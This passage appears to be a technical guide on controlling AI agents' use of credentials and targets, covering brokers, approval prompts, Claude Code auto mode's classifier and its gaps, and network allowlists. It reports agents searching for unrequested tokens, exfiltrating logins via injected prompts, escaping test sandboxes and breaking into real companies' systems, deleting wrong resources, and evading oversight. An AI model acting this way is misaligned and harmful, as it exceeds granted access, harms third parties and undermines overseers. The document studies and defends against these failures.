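| The thief reads the log at once and the team revokes both after two hours | 10 minutes | 2 hours |
| The thief reads the log a day later and nobody notices | None | 88 days, 23 hours and 55 minutes |

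The thief has about 13,000 times longer with the key than with the token in the first case, but only 12 times longer in the second. Short lifetimes therefore help most when nobody notices the leak. Even a 90-day limit is better than none, because leaked secrets tend to get fixed slowly.

The comparison measures time, not damage. At 5,000 rows a second, a program could copy three million customer records in ten minutes, so the token's scope matters as much as its lifetime.

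Short-lived tokens also need renewing. A six-hour job would use at least 24 of them, and the broker needs a longer-lived credential to obtain each one. If that credential is in the agent's context, the 15-minute limit protects very little. An attacker who controls the agent, rather than just a copy of its token, can also keep working as long as the broker issues new ones. The broker should stop issuing tokens when the job ends or someone cancels it.

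### What each choice costs and leaves open

Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, reviews five incidents involving agents' or developers' credentials and identifies four classes of failure:

- **Ambient bearer secrets:** the agent and other programs on the machine can read the credential, and it works from anywhere.
- **In-agent controls:** the safeguards run inside the process they are supposed to restrict, so content that subverts the agent can also disable them.
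- **Over-broad scope:** the credential allows more than the task needs and lasts longer.
- **Missing attribution:** the service can't distinguish the agent from the person it works for, and nothing connects an action to whoever authorised it.

Ganesan says that vaults and proxies solve only part of the first problem, because the secrets they hold are usually still bearer tokens. This seems slightly harsh, since a broker with its own policy check also moves a control out of the agent, which helps with the second problem. But the broker doesn't limit a credential's scope unless someone writes narrow rules, and every request may still reach the service under one shared account.

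The *Agent Authenticator* design is intended to address all four. A separate program keeps a different private key for each service in secure hardware. It gets the identity of the connected site from the harness rather than the model, so the model can't use one site's key to log in to another. A person uses a passkey, a login unlocked with a fingerprint or PIN, to sign a list of permitted services and actions with an expiry date. The service checks the signature and issues a short-lived token bound to the key.

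Ganesan hasn't built a full version of the design, so there are no measurements of how well it works. The hardware can keep the key from being copied, but on most desktop computers it can't confirm which program asked for a signature. Ganesan uses a software check for that, and someone with administrator access could defeat it.

Most tools don't follow this design yet. Ganesan cites a 2025 Astrix Security analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, which found that 88% needed credentials. Static API keys or personal access tokens accounted for 53%, and only 8.5% used OAuth. OAuth use may have grown, but many builders will still need to protect an ordinary key that the service can't narrow or bind.

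The set-up costs below are rough judgements, since none of these sources measured them.

| Choice | Set-up cost | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool code fetches the key | Low: change the tool's inputs and code | A shell may reach the key, which keeps all its rights |
| Separate read-only account | Low: an administrator creates an account | The agent can read everything the account can |
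| Broker | Medium: run a service and write rules for each connection | The agent can misuse any permitted operation, and the broker becomes a target |
| Short-lived OAuth token | Medium: the service must support OAuth | A copy works until it expires, and scopes may be broad |
| Token exchange | High: the login service needs rules for each exchange | The original token still works |
| Token bound to a key | High: the client signs each request and the service checks it | Code that can use the private key can still make requests |
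| *Agent Authenticator* | Very high: nobody has built a full version | The agent can misuse permitted services, and people may approve requests carelessly |

A broker combined with read-only accounts is probably the best starting point for most teams. The broker keeps passwords out of the context, the read-only accounts limit what a misled agent can change, and neither requires the service to support anything new. Token exchange and key binding make more sense where the company already runs a login service that supports them.

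### Replacing the pasted string

In the running example, the user pasted the login for `sales_admin` on the production database. The harness blocks the message before the model reads it and offers a connection that fits the original request:

```
connection: staging-sales-read
host:       staging-db.example
database:   sales
account:    report_tmp_0142
access:     read monthly_sales
expires:    15 minutes after issue
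```

The agent can read all of this because none of it is secret. The broker creates the temporary account on the staging database and keeps the account's password. When the agent asks to run a query through `staging-sales-read`, the broker checks the request, logs in, runs the query and returns the rows. Nobody has to find or type a new password for `report_reader`.

Corvic's vault, as Kenney and colleagues describe it, adds credentials to web requests as headers, which wouldn't work for an ordinary PostgreSQL login, so the broker here has to open the database connection itself. PostgreSQL can set an expiry time for an account's password, but it checks that time only at login, so an open connection would keep working. The broker also has to close the connection after 15 minutes and delete the account.

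To create temporary accounts, the broker needs an account with the right to create them, which is more powerful than `report_reader`. If the team doesn't want the broker to have that much access, a database administrator can create one read-only account and enter its password on the secure page. That password stays valid longer than a temporary account's would, but the agent still never reads it.

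The agent can now finish the report from staging data. If the user wanted production data, the broker will refuse the request because this job has no production connection. Someone authorized to grant that access would have to decide whether to create one.

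## Deciding whether a credential may be used

Whoever decides whether a job may use the production database needs to know not only that the password works, but also whose credential it is, who supplied it, which task and operation it was supplied for, and how long it may be used.

### Five questions about a credential

| Question | Allow | Ask | Block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whose is it? | The user's own, or an account made for this job | A shared account, or the owner is unknown | Someone else's, and that person hasn't agreed |
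| Who supplied it? | Someone entitled to share it | A user whose right to share it is unclear | Nobody: the agent found it somewhere the task didn't mention |
| For which task? | This one | The owner named no task | A different one |
| For which operation? | The one the agent is about to run | The owner gave general access | The agent wants to do more than the owner approved |
| Until when? | The permission is still running | The owner set no end | The permission has expired, or the owner withdrew it |

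The simplest way to combine the answers is to follow the strictest one. One answer in the last column is enough to block the use. Otherwise, one answer in the "Ask" column means the harness has to ask. The owner can still lift a block if, for example, an agent finds a login and reports it instead of using it. Granting the login changes the answer to the second question.

The harness should ask someone who is entitled to decide, and that person is often not the user. In the running example, `sales_admin` probably belongs to whoever runs the production database. Asking the user "are you sure?" would add little, because they already answered by pasting the credential.

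The questions are about the permission because the same operation can be permitted in one case and forbidden in another. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 50 scenarios built on this idea. Each scenario fixes one operation, such as a refund, and has four versions, two permitted and two forbidden, that differ only in the evidence about who allowed it. A forbidden version might have a grant with the wrong scope, a revoked grant, or a grant from someone who couldn't give it. Three security experts labelled the 200 versions independently and all agreed on 186, so people can mostly answer these questions when they have the evidence in front of them.

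Some models can too. Two of the eight reviewers that Jing and colleagues tested got all 160 test cases right. Qwen3Guard, a filter for harmful content, let through 72 of the 80 forbidden requests, which suggests that general safety filters are unsuited to this task.

On a second set of 1,215 requests, taken from public examples for two access-control programs, the best model made 11 mistakes. The programs made none by definition, because their output was the answer key. Where a team can record a credential's owner, task, operation and expiry as data, ordinary code should check them. A model is more useful for judgments that code can't make, such as whether a user's sentence amounts to permission.

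Adding a second model as a check may not help. When Jing and colleagues added another reviewer after the best one, the second reviewer caught the first's only wrong approval but rejected 171 lawful requests.

### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode makes this kind of judgement in a working product, and Anthropic has published much of its design. Anthropic developed it partly in response to incidents recorded in an internal log. In one, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and searched environment variables and configuration files for other API tokens without asking. Anthropic blocks this because the tokens might be meant for a different task. In other incidents, agents uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster and attempted migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a production database.

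Anthropic calls this behaviour overeager. The agent understands the goal and is trying to help, but goes beyond what the user would approve. Auto mode is tuned to catch both this and honest mistakes, such as assuming a shared resource is a test resource.

**What reaches the classifier.** Auto mode's second model, the classifier, reviews only some actions. Actions that match a user's own allow rules normally run immediately, as do file reads and edits within the project. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier. When Claude Code enters auto mode, it suspends allow rules broad enough to run any code, but narrower ones stay in force.

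This leaves two gaps that matter for credentials. An agent can usually open a project file containing a token without any review, so the first check comes when it tries to use the token. And if a developer has an allow rule for a database command, a query to production may never reach the classifier. Anthropic's configuration guide describes a setting, `classifyAllShell`, that closes most of the second gap by suspending every allow rule for shell commands.

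The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own prose or the tool results. Anthropic withholds the prose so that the agent can't use it to cause a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user approved something earlier. It withholds tool results because hostile instructions usually arrive in them. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier caught fewer overeager actions when it was also given the prose and tool results. It missed the fewest when given only the tool calls, but then it blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

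The drawback is that the classifier often can't tell where something came from. If a command names a job that the user never mentioned, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the job up or invented it. The same must be true of a token. Anthropic's current manual page, *Permission modes*, adds that Claude Code's own classifier requests also omit file reads and searches. Of the five questions, auto mode is therefore least able to answer "who supplied it?" The classifier does read notes that a hook attaches to a tool result, so a builder can supply part of the answer with a note such as "this file belongs to another user".

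The check has two stages. The first outputs yes or no in a single token, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags the action, the second stage rereads the same material and reasons about it before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage runs only occasionally.

**What counts as consent.** The user's request sets what the agent may do, and anything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorised until the user approves it. "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them, and asking "can we fix this?" doesn't authorise the fix. To approve a blocked action, the user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, "you can force-push" (overwrite a project's shared history) isn't enough unless the user also names the branch. An approval covers one action unless the user makes it a standing approval.

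Users can also set limits, such as "don't push", which hold until the user lifts them. But the classifier reads these limits from the conversation, so they can be lost when the harness summarises old messages. A deny rule in the settings file avoids this problem and blocks the action before the classifier runs.

Anthropic sorts its blocking rules into hard denials, which no request or explicit consent can override, and soft denials, which a listed exception or a specific request can override. Sending private data outside the organisation is a hard denial by default.

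For credentials, the default rules block searching for usable tokens, printing a live credential into the transcript or a file, and using the host machine's own identity to log in to a cloud service. They allow the agent to read `.env` and send a credential to the service it belongs to. Ordinary development would be very difficult without that exception, but a credential that matches its service isn't necessarily one the agent may use, since a colleague's GitHub login also works on GitHub.

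**When a person takes over.** When auto mode denies an action, it instructs the agent to find a safer approach instead of working around the block. After 3 denials in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In March 2026, runs with no user present stopped at that point. According to Anthropic's manual, they now continue, although the blocked action still doesn't go ahead. Anyone who runs agents overnight may therefore want to build their own automatic stop, given how long blocked agents kept trying in ImpasseBench.

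### The March 2026 results

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless real calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false blocks but lets more dangerous actions through.

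The 17% is about nine misses in only 52 cases. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%, so the real rate could be about half the published one or nearly double it. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may well be harder to catch.

Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 actions are dangerous. This number is an assumption, because Anthropic doesn't publish the real share. The full system would wrongly block 0.4% of the 9,990 harmless actions, or about 40. It would catch about 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and miss about 2 (the confidence interval is 1 to 3). About one block in six would be correct. That would be a poor ratio if every block interrupted a person, but here the agent usually only has to retry once after a false block.

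Using the first stage alone would catch about one more dangerous action but add about 800 false blocks. That isn't worthwhile for all shell commands, but it could be for the much smaller number of actions that use a new credential, because a stricter check there would interrupt far less work.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request) as permission to force-push, or extended a user's approval of one action to a similar later one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

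In the running example, "Try this one" could lead to this mistake. The user is consenting to something, and the phrase appears next to a line that names the production host. A classifier could reasonably classify it as permission to log in, but it cannot check whether the user had the authority to give that permission.

### How people compare

The usual alternative is to ask the user each time. In March, Anthropic reported that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97%. Anthropic attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them.

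The acceptance rate is weak evidence by itself, because if only 10 actions in 10,000 are dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a more direct test of whether people refuse dangerous actions. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work in a test environment and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

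Fatigue seems to be part of the reason. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Auto mode wrongly let through 116 commands, and testers stopped only six of them. Having the same testers check everything it approved would therefore have caught about one in twenty of its misses.

The testers weren't protecting their own projects, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. The commands were also meant to be obviously dangerous, whereas misuse of a credential often looks like sensible problem-solving. The results don't include how many harmless commands either side blocked. Even so, 13.6% is too low for per-command approval to be the main protection for a password.

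### What changed in August 2026

On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. In more recent versions, it is the default for interactive sessions on every plan. The default classifier is now Claude Sonnet 5 instead of Sonnet 4.6, so the March error rates are for an older model.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, and some choose manual approval because the work is risky, so some of the gap may reflect the work rather than the quality of the review. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), for example, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto describes switching out of auto mode when working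 on production infrastructure and checking each call by hand.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier by inserting synthetic misbehaviour into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

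In another commissioned test, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent through hostile content succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But the success rate against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode was only 0.09%, so the result is mostly evidence about the models rather than about auto mode.

Outside researchers Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested the March version of auto mode on requests that deliberately left the target or the scope unclear. It missed 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because edits to project files skip the classifier. The requests were much more ambiguous than ordinary traffic, so this doesn't contradict the 17% figure. The result suggests that auto mode is weakest when the user has been vague, as hurried users often are after an obstacle.

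*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines a different weakness, that a command's text may not reveal what it does. In one of the paper's tasks, the agent runs a script that the project describes as a dependency check, but the script reads `.env` and tries to send the contents out. The paper's system, Caper, first runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace, records which files it read or changed and where it tried to connect, and gives that report to the reviewing model. Caper then keeps or undoes the result.

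| Share of tasks that ended in harm | Mixed development tasks | Harm hidden inside a tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% |
| Caper in place of auto mode's classifier | 10.0% | 6.9% |

Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with a Chinese model as the agent and an OpenAI model as the classifier, so these aren't the rates a Claude customer would see. The comparison between the last two rows is fairer, because both used the same models. Caper also blocked only 2.0% of the harmless versions of the hidden-harm tasks, compared with 3.9% for auto mode.

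For a credential, this means the gate should check which secrets a script opened, not just the script's name. The method doesn't extend to remote systems, because the sealed copy has no network and nothing can undo a deletion on a live database. A query to `prod-db.example` would fail in the sealed copy, and the reviewer would learn only that the agent had tried to connect.

### Why a classifier is not a security boundary

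A classifier judges whether to allow an action and will sometimes be wrong, whereas a security boundary stops the action whatever the agent, the user or an attacker intends. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary on the announcement, accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent confirmation, and would rather run agents without access to data or tools that can do harm.

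Anthropic largely agrees. Crosley recounts in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that a security researcher reported a working attack on auto mode, and that Anthropic replied that auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier. On this view, the real boundary is operating-system isolation together with control of outgoing network traffic. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* likewise says that model-level protection "can't stand alone".

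In one of Anthropic's own exercises, a researcher on an internal attack team persuaded an employee to paste a ready-made prompt into Claude Code. One of the prompt's routine-looking steps was to read the employee's saved cloud login and send it to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A check based on the user's intent would not have caught this, because the instruction came from the user. Either keeping the login file out of the agent's reach or blocking the outgoing request would have stopped it.

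In a second case, reported by an outsider, the credential belonged to an attacker. Anthropic's desktop agent Cowork could reach only approved addresses, one of which was Anthropic's own API. A hostile file gave the agent the attacker's API key, and the agent used it to upload the user's files to the attacker's account. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that accepts only the session's own token. Like the confused deputy, the agent had used legitimate access on someone else's behalf. The proxy prevents this by checking whether the credential belongs to the session, which doesn't require judging anyone's intent.

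The broker and the read-only account, not auto mode, should keep `sales_admin` away from the agent. Auto mode is still worth using, with the classifier reviewing what the agent does within those limits.

### What an approval prompt must show

Some decisions will still need a person, and the evidence on fatigue suggests keeping them few. Anthropic cut its permission prompts by 84% by letting the agent work freely in a sandbox that restricts file writes and blocks network access by default. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro built a gate that automatically approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person on Slack. A harness could also use Slack to send requests to a credential's owner.

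A typical prompt shows a command and asks whether to run it, which leaves the reader to work out everything else. A useful one shows the credential's owner, the target, the operation and the duration. If the user in the running example did need production data, the database's owner might receive this:

```
Problem:    staging-db.example rejected report_reader
Request:    use sales_admin for the monthly sales report
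Owner:      production database team
Source:     pasted by the user from old notes
Target:     prod-db.example (live customer data)
Operation:  read monthly_sales
Also able:  to change and delete sales records
Duration:   this job only, 15 minutes at most

[ Refuse ]  [ Offer a read-only account ]  [ Approve once ]
```

The harness should fill this in from its own records and the pending tool call. If the agent wrote the text, it could make the request sound safer than it is. Auto mode's classifier doesn't read the agent's prose for the same reason. The "also able" line matters because the owner would be lending all of the account's rights. The harness should also check the target before showing it, since approving the wrong server is worse than not approving any.

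A request to use a credential has to be worded for the person reading it. Developers can usually judge a shell command, but Anthropic doesn't expect office workers to, and prefers that an administrator set fixed limits for them. A database owner may not know the agent's tools but will understand "change and delete sales records".

Prompts get duration wrong more often than any other field. "Don't ask again" turns one decision into a standing rule, and in Claude Code it can also save a password to disk. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends a fresh approval for each action that breaks an isolation rule, and calls approving once for many runs inadequate. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a test in which an assistant turned single decisions into broader rules.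 The users were simulated, and a rule that suited one case didn't always suit a later one.

Asking for approval of every query would bring back approval fatigue, so a sensible approval covers one job, on one target, for one kind of operation, with a short time limit. The harness can then allow repeated reads and ask again when the job, target or kind of operation changes, or when the time limit expires.

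It may also help to ask earlier, when Claude proposes a plan. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections are probably about how to do the work, not safety, but people do seem to read plans. If the plan for the sales report listed "log in to staging as `report_reader`, read only", the user could correct it before anything failed, and a later request for `sales_admin` on production would stand out as a change from the plan.

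## Confirming the target before acting

An approval covers a particular target, so the harness has to confirm that the next action will hit that target and not one with a similar name. A successful login can't confirm this, because the wrong company's server will also accept a password that is valid there.

This happened in May 2026, when the testing company Irregular was assessing Google's Gemini. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* relays the account Google gave the Wall Street Journal. Gemini's task was to obtain information from a fictional company. In two runs, it searched for the company's name online, found genuine logins in public code repositories, and used them to get into other companies that had nothing to do with the test.

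Old credentials often still work. A commentary in SC Media cites GitGuardian's finding that 64% of the secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 were still valid in January 2026. A successful login may therefore show only that nobody revoked the credential.

If the target changes during a session, the agent needs fresh authorisation. The new target may belong to someone who hasn't agreed to the action, and the same command may do far more damage there. Whoever approved the first target had no reason to consider either risk.

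### Four tests that reached real systems

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) discloses that Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic later found a fourth incident in stored transcripts that its first search had missed. Irregular built all four tests as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of information.

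Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the prompts stated which systems were in scope or limited where the models could look. The table follows Anthropic's later assessment.

| Model | What happened to the task | Where the model went | How the run ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The model couldn't find the hidden information on the practice system | A real company with almost the same name as the fictional one | The model lost access, in the run Anthropic studied most closely |
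| Internal research model | The practice machine shut down automatically after 24 hours | An unrelated company | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
| Mythos 5 | The model chose a route through a public software registry | 15 outside systems installed its malicious package, and one leaked credentials that it used to enter a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | The model accidentally made the practice machine unreachable | An unrelated organisation's machine | The model used up its token budget |

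Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions on the practice system before it looked for anything else belonging to the fictional company. It then found the real company's web application, recognised that the site and its users were real, downloaded user data and deleted an account. It reasoned that the site must be part of the exercise because the name matched and the site was reachable from the exercise network, but neither fact shows that anyone had given permission.

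Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the model's instructions also included the target's internal addresses, which are better information than a name. Irregular usually checks its made-up names against real companies and websites, but it missed this little-known domain. When the work at the right addresses failed, Opus 4.7 followed the name instead. Giving an agent an address to start from doesn't rule out other targets.

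After its target, a practice machine, shut down, the internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets, by Anthropic's count, in search of a replacement. It treated the internet it could reach as a replica, and the machines near its old target as belonging to other competitors in the exercise. Eventually it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped. This may have been luck, because when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

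In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models had false information about their surroundings. Its later assessment put more of the blame on the models, finding that their reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown each tool result from the incident in isolation, judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly acknowledged this about 1% of the time. A harness therefore shouldn't rely on the agent to notice that it has reached the wrong target.

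### What made the models stop

Anthropic also replayed the Opus 4.7 incident with small additions to the transcript and measured how often the model still acted on the real company's site.

| Addition | Replays in which the model acted on the real site |
| --- | --- |
| None | About 69% |
| A registration record showing a business that was years old | About 67% |
| A banner on the site forbidding access | About 23% |
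| A note in the user's turn forbidding access | 0% |

The model already believed the company was real, so evidence of that made no difference. Evidence that it lacked permission made a large difference, and in nearly all of the remaining cases with the banner, the model only read from the site. The published percentages are all multiples of 1 in 48, which suggests about 48 replays for each version. If so, the true rate for the version reported as 0% could still be several per cent.

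Opus 4.7 could work out that it lacked permission, but its reasoning raised ownership or authorisation in only 1.5% of replays. When Anthropic asked whether it was authorised, it answered yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation, and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not.

Reminders also helped, but their effect faded quickly. Partway through Mythos 5's run, Anthropic told it that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in its context, 55% when it had taken one turn since, and 40% after three turns. A list of targets in the opening prompt could be hundreds of turns old by the time it matters.

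Anthropic then built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outside party's system, in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic warns against reading much into the absolute rates. The automated auditor running the exercise tried to draw out bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often ordinary work creates similar conditions. The two newer models did serious harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. The comparison also doesn't show steady improvement, since Opus 4.7, the model that attacked the real company, scored 22%. Mythos 5 looks like an outlier.

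The exercise did state a scope, though, and the newer models still went beyond it in nearly a third of runs. In July, Anthropic thought its models would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompts had explained which systems were in scope. Clear prompts probably help, but these results suggest a builder also needs a check outside the model.

### What other developers and testers found

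Gemini guessed a password in its third break-in. Google disclosed the incidents only after the Wall Street Journal contacted it. According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL’s Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report*, Google said the model stopped each time it recognised a real company, caused no harm and had acted appropriately. Stopping is better than carrying on, but Gemini recognised each company only after logging in, whereas a check on the target would have come before the login.

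In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a locked-down test environment by exploiting an unknown security flaw, then broke into Hugging Face. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI disclosed that the agents had used exposed login credentials to enter four accounts on four public services. They relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another, and only looked at the other two. The agents were using other people's accounts as tools, not mistaking one company for another, so a target check has to cover every system an agent touches on the way to its goal.

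The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in 1 of its 35 runs. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, so they aren't 19 independent failures. AISI found no real-world harm from the actions.

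According to OpenAI, AISI's prompt identified the networks that were in scope and named several systems that were out of scope, but it didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. Everything on the internet was therefore on neither list. A rule that forbids anything not on the permitted list would close this gap.

### What the tests show about ordinary use

All these models were told to break into something, and they ran without the filters that normally block cyberattacks. Several also faced a task they couldn't complete. The incidents therefore can't show how often an agent doing ordinary work, such as writing a sales report, would attack a third party's server. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and AISI says it can't yet tell how likely it is outside these conditions. Even in its own tests, Irregular puts the rate at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations.

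That low rate is compatible with the 69% for Opus 4.7 because most runs never came across a real company, whereas Anthropic's replays began where the model had just found one.

The tests are still relevant to ordinary work, because the mistake doesn't depend on hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol made the same mistake when it couldn't find three virtual machines that a user wanted to delete and deleted three others instead. The Claude models had also kept their normal safety training. In simulated software, data and operations work, Mythos 5 tried to leave its sandbox in 59% of runs and Opus 5 in 15%, though Mythos 5.1 never did. The missing filters probably explain much of how far the models got, but not why they chose the wrong target.

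Anthropic calculated that auto mode's classifier, one of the usual safeguards, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's, perhaps because that run looked like a normal exercise. A list of permitted addresses applies regardless of how normal the activity looks.

### Writing down the permitted targets

The procedure starts with a record, which someone entitled to approve the work completes before the agent begins. For the sales report, it might look like this:

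```
job:          monthly sales report
host:         staging-db.example
address:      192.0.2.14
port:         5432
database:     sales
account:      report_tmp_0142
owner:        staging database team
approved by:  on-call lead, staging database team
operations:   read monthly_sales
valid:        7 December 2026, 14:00 to 14:15 UTC
if no reply:  retry for 5 minutes, then stop and report
```

The "approved by" line records who approved the target, which Opus 4.7 rarely asked. If nobody can fill it in, the job doesn't have permission. The harness should keep the record where the agent can't edit it. The agent can propose a new target, but only the target's owner, or someone acting for the owner, can add it to the record.

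Every entry needs an identifier that refers to exactly one thing. For a cloud machine, that is the provider's instance ID, not the label a colleague gave it. For a scheduled job, it is the job number, and for a code repository, the hosting site, owner and repository name together. "Cancel my job" went wrong because the agent had to match a description to a name. The harness can accept a description from the user as long as it looks up the exact identifier and shows it before anyone approves the action.

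The record should list any acceptable substitutes in advance. If the report could use a standby copy of the staging database, the owner can add that server to the record. The agent can then switch to it without asking, because the owner has already approved it.

### Checking again when the agent makes the call

A correct record can go out of date. Domain names change owners, cloud providers reassign addresses, and someone can register a name that was fictional last month. Irregular now plans to recheck the names in its tests before each run. An agent's harness should check before each call, because Irregular found that the trouble usually started late in a run, often after hundreds of turns.

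1. The harness reads the host, port, database and account from the pending call, after filling in any settings that the command leaves out.
2. It compares each value with the record and requires an exact match.
3. It looks up the hostname's current address and compares that too.
4. It connects to the address it has just checked. If it looked up the name a second time, it could get a different answer.
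5. It verifies the server's certificate, which shows that the server holds a key issued for that hostname.
6. It checks that the operation is on the list and that the time window is still open.

The address check needs some flexibility because many cloud databases change address routinely, and a harness that stopped each time would create new obstacles. For those services, the record can give the provider's address range, and the harness can rely more on the certificate.

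None of these steps will detect that an administrator has mistakenly pointed the staging hostname at the production database. A simple precaution is to store the word "staging" or "production" in a small table inside each database and have the broker read it straight after login. Teams often refresh staging by copying production over it, which also copies the label, so the refresh script has to change it back to "staging".

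### Limiting the network

A network allowlist blocks the agent's machine from reaching any destination not on the list. It should run outside that machine, where the agent can't change it. It covers connections that don't pass through the harness as separate calls, such as those a script makes while it runs. If Irregular's environments had enforced one, Opus 4.7 couldn't have reached the real company's website, regardless of how it had classified the site.

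Neither Anthropic nor Irregular realised the connection was open. Before a job starts, the harness should try to reach an outside address that isn't on the list and block the job if the attempt succeeds.

Allowlists are weakest with shared services. An allowlist that permits GitHub for one project also permits the rest of GitHub, including other people's accounts. AISI's agents did much of their damage there. For such services, the broker has to check the account and repository in each request. If agents only need the internet for software packages, an internal copy of the approved packages is safer than an open connection. AISI now requires a reason for internet access in its tests instead of granting it by default.

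A network allowlist also can't distinguish between two databases on the same server. The target record can, because it names the database.

### Stopping when the target can't be reached

If the listed target doesn't respond, the harness can let the agent retry it for a few minutes but should not let it try a different target. If the retries fail, the job should end with a report that gives the target, the error and the time of the last attempt.

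Telling a model that it may stop can make it more likely to give up on an impossible task. Anthropic replayed the internal research model's run with an instruction that it could end the task, without penalty, if an environment fault made it impossible. The model gave up within four turns every time if it got the instruction when it discovered that its target was down. If the instruction came later, when the model was already considering whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time. As with the ticket tool in ImpasseBench, the option seems to work best if the agent has it from the start.

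The option to abort also has to work. The early version of Opus 4.6 recognised that its task had become impossible and used a command to abort it, but a fault in Anthropic's harness kept the run going. The model tried to abort seven more times, and between attempts it broke into another organisation's machine. The harness should therefore end the job when the retry period runs out, without waiting for the agent to ask.

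### Proving ownership of a target

Users sometimes ask to add a target and say that they own it. For a read-only query on a company's own test database, the company's list of database owners may be enough to confirm this. Security testing needs stronger proof, because the same work without permission is an attack. Criminals have claimed to be carrying out authorised tests, and models have accepted the claim without evidence.

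| Proof | What it shows | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control of a domain | The user can change the domain's settings now | Whether the user speaks for the owner, and who owns other services that use the name |
| A signed scope document | A named person agreed to particular targets, operations and dates | Whether the signature is genuine and the signer had the authority |
| A verified-user programme | The provider has checked who the user is and what kind of work they do | Whether this target belongs to them or their client |

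To check that the user controls a domain, the harness generates a random code and asks the user to publish it in the domain's DNS records, the public settings that direct traffic for the name. Someone who only knows the domain name can't do this. The code should be new each time, because a former employee might still have an old one. Controlling the main domain doesn't prove that the user owns everything under it, since a company's shop or help desk may run on another firm's servers.

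A scope document should contain the same fields as the target record, so that someone can copy them across without interpreting them. Whoever checks it should contact the signer through the organisation's public switchboard or an existing contract, not through the phone number in the document. The agent shouldn't judge the document itself, because it sees a forged letter only as text in its context and may accept it too readily if doing so lets it finish its task.

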